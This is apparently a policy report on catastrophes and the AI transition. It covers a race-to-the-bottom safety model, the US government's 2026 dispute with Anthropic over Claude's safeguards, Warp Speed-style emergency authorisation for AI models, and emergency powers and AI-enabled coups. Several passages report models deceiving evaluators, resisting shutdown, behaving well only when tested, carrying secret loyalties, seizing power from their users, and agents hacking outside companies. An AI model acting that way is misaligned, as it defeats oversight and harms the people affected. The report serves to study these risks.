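*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how hostility could lead to carelessness. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

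Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth e × s. The gain is therefore εes/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

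s = μ / (e × n), if μ is less than e × n; otherwise s = 1

Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It increases with μ, the variation in skill between teams, because a team gains little by skipping precautions when skill varies widely.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The table applies their formulas to two teams with μ = 1.

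| Enmity (e) | Safety level if nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster if each team knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The direction of these percentages matters more than their exact values, which are not forecasts because nobody knows the right value of μ for AI. An engineer at one American company might be disappointed if another built powerful AI first, but would hardly see it as a catastrophe, so enmity between the companies is low. For two countries at war, the other side's success could mean defeat, occupation or worse. If war raised enmity (e) from 0.25 to 1, the chance of disaster in this example would rise by between 20 and 50 percentage points,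 depending on what the teams knew.

War might also lead governments to merge competing companies into national projects, which would reduce the number of competitors, n. In the version of the model where nobody knows any competitor's capability, including their own, and μ = 1, five companies with an enmity (e) of 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Two national projects with an enmity of 1 choose a level of 0.5, and the chance falls to 50 per cent. The merger reduces the risk by more than the added enmity raises it. In the model, war therefore makes the race safer only if it reduces e × n.

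In the model, teams take the fewest risks when they know neither their own progress nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader who knows that a rival is close. Wartime secrecy would not produce this kind of ignorance, because each side would still know its own progress. In the example, hiding that progress from the rival makes no difference to the chance of disaster at full enmity and increases it at lower levels of enmity.

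The teams in the model know the odds, but governments at war may not, and may assume the worst. American physicists hurried partly because they did not know how far Germany had got, and a country that overestimates its rival could cut safety more than the formula predicts. The model also leaves out negotiation, inspection, sabotage, and enmity above 1, at which each side would prefer a disaster to the other's victory. Compton's remark about the Nazis implies an enmity below 1 even in 1942, but survivors of a nuclear attack might prefer a disaster to victory by the country that attacked them.

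### How the US government has pressed AI developers

The United States could already use the Defense Production Act to direct AI companies in a war. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes its well-tested powers from its untested ones. The president can make a company put government orders first for products it already sells, and officials regularly use this power. The president can also make a company accept a contract, or control how it distributes its goods and services, but governments have rarely used these allocation powers since the 1950s. Another part of the Act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, in an order that has since been revoked.

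In February 2026 the government threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or to develop weapons that fire without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told his department in January to require AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Otherwise he would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Act to force it to adapt its model. A defence official told Axios that talks had continued only because "we need them and we need them now".

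Whether the Act would have worked depends on what Hegseth wanted. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have had a reasonable case for demanding the existing model without the contractual limits, because it could argue that it was changing only the terms of sale. He thinks it would have had a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safeguards, since that looks more like ordering a new product. He adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour.

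Anthropic did not give in, and Hegseth chose to exclude it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March Hegseth and President Trump designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

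Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August the California judge ruled the measures before her "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the difference to the wording of the laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers interference by "any person". In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in late November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court probably would.

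To support its case, the government cited an agency where Claude would not help researchers with some of their questions, and a warning from Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during fighting. The dispute was over who decides how the military uses AI, not whether AI systems reliably do what their users intend. Armed forces have good reasons to want reliable systems, and a wartime government might pay for research that made AI more obedient. This would reduce the danger of losing control to AI systems, but it could help a small group entrench itself in power.

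Hegseth delivered his ultimatum a few days before the war with Iran began, so the war did not cause this dispute, but it did affect how the courts handled it. In April the Washington judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted in MeriTalk). After a nuclear attack, judges would probably defer to the government even more.

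The episode also shows how a government can weaken a developer's limits without ordering anyone to remove them. By the time of the ultimatum, other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. When a government excludes the company with the strictest limits, the others get its contracts and see what happens to a company that refuses. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that the ruling could let officials exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

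The United States could exclude Anthropic because it had other suppliers and was fighting a much weaker country. In a war for survival, with half its data centres gone, it would have more reason to take over a developer than to exclude one. Officials already use the Defense Production Act to deal with wartime shortages. In October 2026 Trump invoked part of it to offer financial incentives for oil production after the conflict with Iran pushed up fuel prices, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

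### When a damaged country cannot race

A catastrophe could leave a government with strong reasons to race to build AI but without the means, because a crash programme needs a working country to support it. Several countries at war in the early 1940s knew that an atomic bomb might be possible, but only the United States, whose mainland was almost untouched, built one before the war ended. The German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and kept its project small. Norwegian saboteurs damaged the plant that supplied the project with heavy water. In April 1945 an American air raid on Tokyo destroyed the main equipment of Japan's small programme.

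But the Soviet Union shows that ruin does not always prevent a race. It lost about 27 million people in the war, yet Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945. The work continued through a famine in 1946 and 1947, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in 1949. They had information from spies, factories in the east that the Germans had never reached, and proof from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. A damaged country trying to build advanced AI would have similar advantages if it had copies of existing models. It would have more trouble replacing chips than the Soviet Union had finding uranium, because no country can currently make the most advanced chips alone.

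The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that if American or Chinese leaders realised during a war how powerful AI could become, there would be secret crash programmes, assassinations, attacks on fabs and data centres, and little room for safety research. It adds that enough sabotage by both sides could delay advanced AI considerably. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of such sabotage might deter governments from racing for dominance.

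Relying on sabotage to slow the race would be risky. Each side would hide its data centres and tell fewer people what it was building, which would make outside inspection harder. Attacks that destroyed half of each side's chips would leave the race as close as before and the two sides more hostile. Sabotage would also have to continue for as long as either side could rebuild, and any attack might restart the wider war.

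A careless race is most likely after a war that leaves the leading AI powers hostile but still able to build AI. A conventional war over Taiwan fits this description, since the United States and China would keep most of their chips and staff. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might frighten other governments into arming faster, or, if its soot blocked enough sunlight to cause widespread famine, leave them unable to. A large nuclear exchange between the United States and China would probably rule out any crash programme for years. The survivors might start one later if they had enough electricity and chips and still feared what the other side was building. The Soviet Union did this with the atomic bomb after the Second World War.

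## Emergency authorisation and Operation Warp Speed as models for faster AI oversight

A government can act quickly and still require safety checks. People who call for an "Operation Warp Speed for AI" usually have only the COVID-19 vaccines in mind. The United States began using them in 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus, and its regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), still required large trials. But the FDA also authorised a malaria drug that did not work against COVID-19, and let companies sell antibody tests that nobody else had checked.

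### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The health and defence departments ran it together, aiming for 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. They had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors.

A company normally develops a vaccine one step at a time. It tests the vaccine in cells and animals, then in fewer than 100 people (phase 1), then in dozens or hundreds (phase 2), and then in thousands or tens of thousands (phase 3). Two companies told GAO that they work in this order partly to limit their financial risk. Each phase is expensive, and its results help a company decide whether to pay for the next one. If the government took on that risk, companies could start the later steps sooner.

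Warp Speed backed six vaccines based on three technologies, so that one failure would not end the programme. The companies also overlapped the phases of their trials. All five that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. One company said it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time it took three weeks.

Companies also began large-scale production before they had trial results, and the government paid for much of it. In July 2020 the government agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorised the vaccine. GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) dates the production awards for the six vaccines to between July and November 2020, before any of them was authorised. A 2005 law allowed the health secretary to protect the companies from most lawsuits, but not those over wilful misconduct.

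| Step | What companies did faster or overlapped | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | At least half of the companies began human trials before finishing some of them | Every company tested its vaccine in animals |
| Early human trials | Later phases began before earlier ones ended | A small group received the vaccine before thousands did |
| Large trials | Companies prepared them in weeks instead of months | Tens of thousands of volunteers, with a placebo group |
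| Safety follow-up | About two months before authorisation, instead of at least six before full approval | Follow-up continued afterwards |
| Production | Factories started before the results arrived | The FDA's manufacturing standards |

The trial behind the first authorisation, for Pfizer's vaccine, provided safety data on 18,801 people who received the vaccine and 18,785 who received a placebo, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Issues Emergency Use Authorization for First COVID-19 Vaccine*. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines were both about 95 per cent effective, and the first Americans outside the trials received one on 14 December 2020. Production went less well. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they owed by the end of March, and one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week.

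The risks Operation Warp Speed took were mostly financial. If a vaccine fails its trial after a company has made millions of doses, taxpayers lose the money but the public never receives the vaccine. The shorter follow-up and unfinished animal studies involved some medical risk, which the companies reduced by using data from earlier vaccines of the same type.

### The legal test, and the higher bar for vaccines

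An emergency use authorisation lets Americans use a medical product before the FDA has fully approved it. The health secretary must first declare an emergency. The FDA must then find it "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective", and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks (FDA, 2020). There must also be no adequate approved alternative. The law requires data from well-controlled trials only if they are available, whereas full approval requires substantial evidence that the product works.

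The FDA asked for much more than this legal minimum for COVID-19 vaccines, which hundreds of millions of healthy people would take. In October 2020 it told companies to follow their phase 3 volunteers for a median of at least two months after the last dose. It also wanted safety data on more than 3,000 vaccine recipients. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Two-Month Safety Window For COVID Vaccines Based On Adverse Events*, the FDA chose two months because its analysis of other vaccines had found that 90 per cent of adverse events occurred within 42 days.

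The administration's opposition held up these rules for several weeks, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020). The rules made it unlikely that President Trump would have a vaccine before the November election, as Medical Xpress' *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) pointed out. Krause and Gruber (2020), two senior FDA vaccine officials, defended the rules in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, arguing that confidence in a vaccine would depend on how rigorously the FDA judged it.

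An independent panel met in public on 10 December to discuss Pfizer's data, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. The FDA had published its own analysis for the meeting. In its *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency acknowledged that it did not know how long protection would last and had little data on whether the vaccine stopped people from infecting others.

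Even a trial of this size can miss a rare harm. If n people take a product and none of them suffers a given harm, a standard approximation gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

upper limit (95 per cent confidence) ≈ 3/n

In Pfizer's trial, 18,801 people received the vaccine, which was enough to reliably detect only side effects that affect at least about 1 in 6,300 people. Early monitoring after the authorisation found 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses. At that rate, giving 18,801 people one dose each would be expected to cause only 0.2 cases. The trial had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. Doctors found the problem within weeks because they were looking for it, and they could treat it because most cases began within 15 minutes of the injection.

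The FDA can revoke an authorisation when the emergency ends, when the product no longer meets the legal criteria, or when public health or safety requires it. It can also restrict use while it investigates. In April 2021 officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after finding six cases of a rare blood clot among nearly 7 million vaccinated people, then allowed its use again with a warning.

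### Hydroxychloroquine and the antibody tests

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine for hospitalised COVID-19 patients who could not join a trial. The FDA had laboratory results, a brief report on 100 patients in China and a non-randomised French study of 20 patients. Doctors had used both drugs against malaria for decades, so the risk looked low, and many were already prescribing them for COVID-19.

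The FDA withdrew the authorisation 79 days later. A large randomised trial had found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, and a trial of 150 patients had found that it did not clear the virus faster. FDA reviewers had also re-examined the original laboratory studies and concluded that the authorised doses would get too little free drug into the lungs to act on the virus, while a high enough dose would be too toxic. Better or less rushed reviewers might have noticed the dosing problem in March.

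Trump had repeatedly promoted the antimalarial drugs, and critics accused the FDA of putting politics ahead of science, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020). Rick Bright, a former head of the agency that requested the authorisation, objected that some of the imported doses came from factories the FDA had not inspected. The FDA replied that it had tested samples, according to the Associated Press's *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020).

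Checks on antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the disease, were even looser. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell them without any authorisation if they had checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. More than a hundred reached the market, and many were inaccurate. In May the FDA began requiring commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation, and two of its officials later called the original policy flawed.

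Small error rates mattered because few people had yet been infected. Suppose 5 per cent of a city has had the disease, and a test correctly identifies 90 per cent of those people but wrongly gives a positive result to 5 per cent of everyone else. Of every 10,000 people tested, 450 get a correct positive result and 475 a false one. More than half of those who test positive have therefore not had the disease, and may take risks because they think they have some immunity.

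The vaccines and hydroxychloroquine went through the same legal procedure, so the procedure does not explain why the vaccine decision was much better. For the vaccines, the FDA set its requirements before it saw the results and then waited for randomised trials, despite pressure from the president. Any AI version of emergency authorisation would depend on whether officials could do the same.

### What would correspond to a vaccine trial in AI

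Each part of the vaccine process has a rough equivalent in AI, but all of them are weaker.

| Vaccine process | Closest equivalent for an AI model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of increasing size | Tests on an isolated system, then a few vetted users, then wider access | The model may behave differently when it is being tested |
| Endpoint fixed in advance | A maximum rate of dangerous answers or unauthorised actions | Nobody agrees on what to measure or how low the rate must be |
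| Two months of follow-up | Monitoring of real use | Harm has no typical delay |
| Independent public panel | Outside evaluators with full access to the model | Much of the evidence may be secret |
| Withdrawal | The developer shuts off access | Downloaded or stolen copies keep working |

The hardest part to copy is the endpoint, which in a vaccine trial is the number of people in each group who fall ill. AI evaluators can measure something similar for a narrow question, such as whether a model helps people make a pathogen. They can give the model to half of a group of volunteers, give the other half only an internet search, and compare their plans. But a reassuring result would not tell them whether the same model might break into a computer network. Developers sell one model for thousands of purposes, so no single trial could cover them all.

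Unlike a vaccine, an AI model can also react to being tested. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) notes that advanced models have tried to deceive evaluators and resist being shut down in controlled tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every check. Vaccine side effects usually appear within 42 days of a dose, but there is no similar window for problems with an AI model. A criminal might find a way around its safeguards on the day it is released or a year later.

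Withdrawal works for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. If the developer has published the weights, or a foreign government has stolen them, nobody can recall the copies.

AI tests also put different people at risk than vaccine trials do. Trial volunteers consent, and American law requires officials to make sure that people offered an emergency product know they may refuse it. Testing a vaccine on fewer than 100 people limits the harm to those people, but even a small test of a capable AI system can hurt outsiders, whom nobody asks for consent. The companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026, for example, had not been asked. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites that episode as a reason to redirect the industry.

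### A request for an unreleased model during a pandemic

Suppose a virus is killing several times as many people as COVID-19 did. A developer has an unreleased model that seems unusually good at biology, but its safety tests will take six more months. The government wants to start using the model in three weeks to design a vaccine.

Officials should start by asking how much time the model would save. Coller notes in *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats* that in 2020 scientists designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Trials and production took most of the rest of the year. For a similar virus, even a model that designed a vaccine instantly would save only days. It could save years for a virus more like HIV, for which researchers have found no vaccine in four decades. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the virus as well as the number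 of deaths.

If the model looked useful, officials could copy the parts of Warp Speed that risked only money. Several teams could run tests at the same time. Engineers could prepare an isolated data centre before the results came in, even though the work would be wasted if the model failed. Officials could also ask other developers for their models in case one failed.

In three weeks, evaluators could probably learn:

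- whether the model's designs match good vaccines whose test results have never been published, so that it could not have learned the answers in training
- whether experts with a fixed number of hours can get it to explain how to make the virus more dangerous
- how often it tries to do something unauthorised over several thousand tasks.

The tests could not rule out rare failures. Suppose the model completes 10,000 test tasks without a single unauthorised action. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.03 per cent. If scientists then gave it 100,000 tasks a day for a month, it could fail 900 times. To reduce that to one expected failure, evaluators would need 9 million test tasks without a failure. Even that result would hold only if the tests resembled real use and the model did not behave better because it was being tested. Three weeks would also be too short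 to show whether the safeguards would withstand months of attempts to break them.

Evaluators would have much less to prove if the government sought to authorise only a narrow use of the model. For example, it could let 50 vetted vaccine scientists use the model for 90 days on machines with no internet connection, and record everything they did. Any vaccine the model designed would still have to go through the usual human trials, which would catch most bad designs. Those trials would not detect theft of the model's weights or a scientist secretly asking it for a deadlier virus, so the review should concentrate on these dangers.

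Officials should also decide in advance which findings would end the authorisation. Otherwise they would be choosing a standard while people were dying and a popular project was under way, when political pressure would be greatest. Deleting the government's copy would stop further use but would not erase any dangerous design that someone had already taken. In a bad enough pandemic, three weeks of testing could justify limited use of this kind, but not releasing the model to the public.

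### Emergency exemptions in AI law

Article 46 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act already lets a national authority allow the use of a particular high-risk AI system before the developer has completed the usual assessment, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission lasts for a limited time while the assessment continues. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can use a system first and request permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

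This exemption is stricter than the American one for medicines. The FDA can accept weaker evidence in an emergency, but a European authority must still conclude that the AI system meets the Act's requirements. The exemption also applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that help run power grids or select job applicants, while separate rules govern the general-purpose models underneath them. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the exemption currently has little effect.

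The United States has no equivalent exemption for AI because no federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Vaccine makers need emergency authorisation because selling an unapproved vaccine is illegal. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary system in which the government could examine some models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order also provides for secret tests run by the National Security Agency. But the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

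The agencies had until 1 August to design the system. Leicht wrote in *Locked Down* in August that the administration had refused to publish it. In the pandemic example, an American developer could therefore give the government its model the same afternoon, and no federal law would require anyone to review it. Emergency authorisation for vaccines relaxes an existing check, whereas an emergency authorisation for AI in the United States would add one.

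### Proposals that invoke Warp Speed or the Manhattan Project

Most proposals that invoke emergency authorisation or Operation Warp Speed aim to build more powerful AI faster. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, July 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye argued that the government should set goals and tests for an AI system able to do ten years of AI research in one. He also wanted it to fund ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and protect developers from spies. Laye was certain that this could succeed within a year.

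Laye based his plan partly on a workshop at which six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered how the government might take part in advanced AI. They doubted that the government could run something like the Manhattan Project, because private companies employ most of the leading researchers. Laye thought Warp Speed, in which companies did the work and the government helped, was a better fit. But his plan copies Warp Speed's funding and coordination without including anything like the FDA. The government would set the tests for a system it badly wanted to succeed, which is closer to what happened with hydroxychloroquine.

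The Manhattan Project comparison has gone further in official policy. In 2024 a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. In 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research, and his order compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The physicist Max Tegmark replied to the commission that "an AGI race is a suicide race," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile account of this policy.

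Townhall's article suggests that the Genesis Mission should instead aim to cure cancer before Trump's term ends. It also proposes that developers commit at least 75 per cent of their computing power to serving users instead of improving their own AI. The outside evaluators that developers agreed to admit under a White House accord in September 2026 would check that they kept this commitment. Measuring how a company uses its chips is much easier than measuring whether a model is safe, so this part of the plan might work even without an agreed safety test.

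Other proposals apply the same urgency to safety. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes that the government bring the leading companies together to share their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. The Institute for Progress has published a plan for a national "sprint" to protect AI systems from the most capable hackers, including those working for foreign governments. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends seven safety features that the government would need if it took direct control of AGI development.

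Safety sprints fit the vaccine model best where the problem is mainly engineering. Engineers already know many ways to protect a data centre, so money and parallel work should help. Alignment is a less certain target because its researchers lack two advantages that Warp Speed's companies had. Those companies were adapting technologies that scientists had studied for years, and they could tell within months whether a vaccine worked.

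The FDA also had trained reviewers, trial rules and an independent panel before COVID-19 emerged. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes giving the government some of this capacity for AI, including a team that could send emergency assessments directly to the president. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that their preferred way of slowing dangerous AI research will be impossible unless the government prepares now. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND's September 2026 strategy calls for "break-glass plans" for AI crises.

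Coller wants a permanent Warp Speed for biological threats, including pathogens designed with AI. He accepts that it might go unused for decades, and thinks only a law could keep it running through several presidencies. An emergency team of AI reviewers would face the same problem, although they could practise on each new model. In October 2026 Trump gave a new Super Intelligence Force 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role in AI should be, reportedly including how it should respond to AI incidents.

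## Emergency powers, democracy and the values of those who survive

A nuclear war or severe pandemic would give governments a reason to relax the checks on their own power. Many constitutions let a leader rule by decree, censor the press or suspend some rights until an emergency ends. A leader who took these powers during the AI transition might also gain control of the most capable AI systems and use them to stay in power.

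### How control of AI could narrow

In normal times, a leader who wants to misuse AI needs many other people to cooperate. The legislature has to provide money, judges can block orders, companies can refuse to sell, and officials and soldiers can refuse to obey. A catastrophe could weaken all these limits. The leader could bypass the legislature by decree. Judges tend to defer to the government in wartime, as they did in the Anthropic case. Bombing or illness might stop courts and parliaments from meeting.

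A government could also seize data centres or merge the leading AI companies into one national project. That would remove a limit that competition now places on officials. An official who wants a model without certain safeguards currently has to find a company willing to supply it, and people at several companies know roughly what the best models can do. In a single secret project, far fewer people would know this, and only some of them would be able to refuse the official's request.

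AI could then replace the officials and soldiers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It points out that even dictators now need people to fight for them and run the government. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI workforces loyal to one leader, and about AI systems with secret loyalties that inspectors would struggle to detect. They also worry that a few people could have sole access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking.

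A catastrophe could increase these dangers even if nobody was planning a coup. If a pandemic kept officials at home, governments would want AI to do the officials' work. Armed forces at war would want systems that never refused an order. Secrecy would stop most legislators and judges from inspecting the best models. Each step might look sensible at the time, but a later leader could exploit all of them.

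Human refusal is a strong limit on coups partly because people decide separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs 20 commanders and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI system replaced them, the copies would probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all obey would be close to 90 per cent. Real commanders influence each other, so the true gap would be smaller.

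South Korea shows how much the reluctance of security forces can matter. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and ordered the army to seize the National Assembly and suspend its work. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* attributes his failure to a rapid public response, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces. Armed machines programmed to follow Yoon's orders would have done so without that hesitation, and the crowds outside might have been less willing to face them.

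No government can run its army this way yet, and the argument about AI coups is theoretical. In the near term, emergency powers would probably still work through police, decrees and control of the press. But they could remove checks a few years before AI is good enough to make the change permanent. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses military coups, private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Of these, a catastrophe would most help elected leaders, because they would already hold the emergency powers.

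An AI-enabled coup could also increase the danger from AI. A commenter on an online summary of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with a great deal, and could not easily use other humans to control it. An AI system with aims of its own might then easily take power from them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures take time, and a government in an emergency would find it easier to use one supplier and postpone the audits.

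### What states of emergency have done to democracies

The best-known statistical evidence comes from the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to decline during a state of emergency. The data came from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that combines thousands of experts' judgements on individual countries. A later edition of the study, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), put the figure at 75 per cent.

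These are relative increases, so their importance depends on how common decline is. Suppose a democracy has a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in a normal year. A 75 per cent increase raises that to 3.5 per cent, and raises the total chance over a three-year emergency from about 6 to 10 per cent. Most democracies would still avoid decline, but those that did not could collapse. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney count 54 substantial declines or breakdowns in the data. When a substantial decline coincided with a state of emergency, 86 per cent of the democracies later collapsed.

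The association does not prove that emergency powers cause the decline. Lührmann and Rooney adjusted for differences such as economic development and inequality, but they could not adjust for leaders' intentions. A president who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, so the declaration may be a symptom of the decline. Lührmann and Rooney compare it to a fever, which can be a sign of illness and also make the patient worse. Pavlović (2023) argues that autocratic leaders are most likely to exploit an emergency when they fear losing the next election.

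Turkey probably had both problems. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party had been weakening the courts and press for years before soldiers attempted a coup in July 2016. Under the emergency that followed, the government arrested tens of thousands of people, dismissed far more from their jobs, and changed the constitution to give the president much greater power. The emergency ended in 2018, but the new constitution remained. Hungary was similar. Viktor Orbán's government had been dismantling checks on its power since 2010. From 2015 it declared overlapping emergencies over migration, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, and used its emergency powers for unrelated matters.

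The Israel Democracy Institute compared Turkey and Hungary with South Korea, India and Venezuela, and concluded that emergencies had sped up the weakening of democracy. But it chose five countries where democracy had already weakened substantially. A fair test would also include countries that declared emergencies and stayed democratic, and the institute acknowledges there are many.

Comparing emergencies by cause is more informative. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) used data on 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. Democracy declined when governments declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest, while emergencies over terrorism had no detectable effect. After emergencies over natural disasters, most measures of democracy improved. *The abuse of emergency provisions* (Peltz) found a similar pattern in established democracies between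 1973 and 2018, where emergencies over domestic man-made events were associated with democratic decline but those over natural disasters were not.

Democracy suffers less after natural disasters than during conflict, though both can lead to emergency powers. This suggests that much of the harm comes from conflict, or from leaders who use it as an excuse, rather than from the powers alone. Disasters can even weaken a government's control. After the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, the press criticised the authorities much more openly and opposition groups gained influence. Rydén and colleagues found that such gains were short-lived, and that the average change in a year with a disaster was only about 0.01 to 0.03 on scales from 0 to 1.

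The estimate for disaster emergencies was far larger, at 0.22 on V-Dem's scale of electoral democracy, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 0.06 to 0.37. A rise of a fifth of the scale seems too big for a flood to cause, so the direction is more believable than the size. An event needed only ten deaths to count as a disaster, but a virus that killed 50 million people would give a leader a much better excuse to keep emergency powers, and might make the public more willing to accept them.

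Nuclear war is the clearer case, because it combines armed conflict with an emergency that could last for years. A war would probably weaken democracy in the countries that fought it, though part of the damage would happen even if nobody declared an emergency. If half of the association Lührmann and Rooney found is causal, declaring an emergency raises the three-year chance of decline in the earlier example from 6 to 8 per cent, rather than to 10. This calculation applies only to democracies. The Chinese leadership already controls the courts, legislature and press, so it would have less power to gain from an emergency.

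Declaring an emergency is also only one way to weaken democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, finds little firm evidence for the common claim that terrorism destroys democracies. It tentatively suggests that terrorism does less harm through emergency powers than through the build-up of security forces and a more hostile style of politics. A war could do harm in the same ways, and an AI surveillance system built to find saboteurs would still be there after the emergency laws expired.

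### Which emergency powers lapsed

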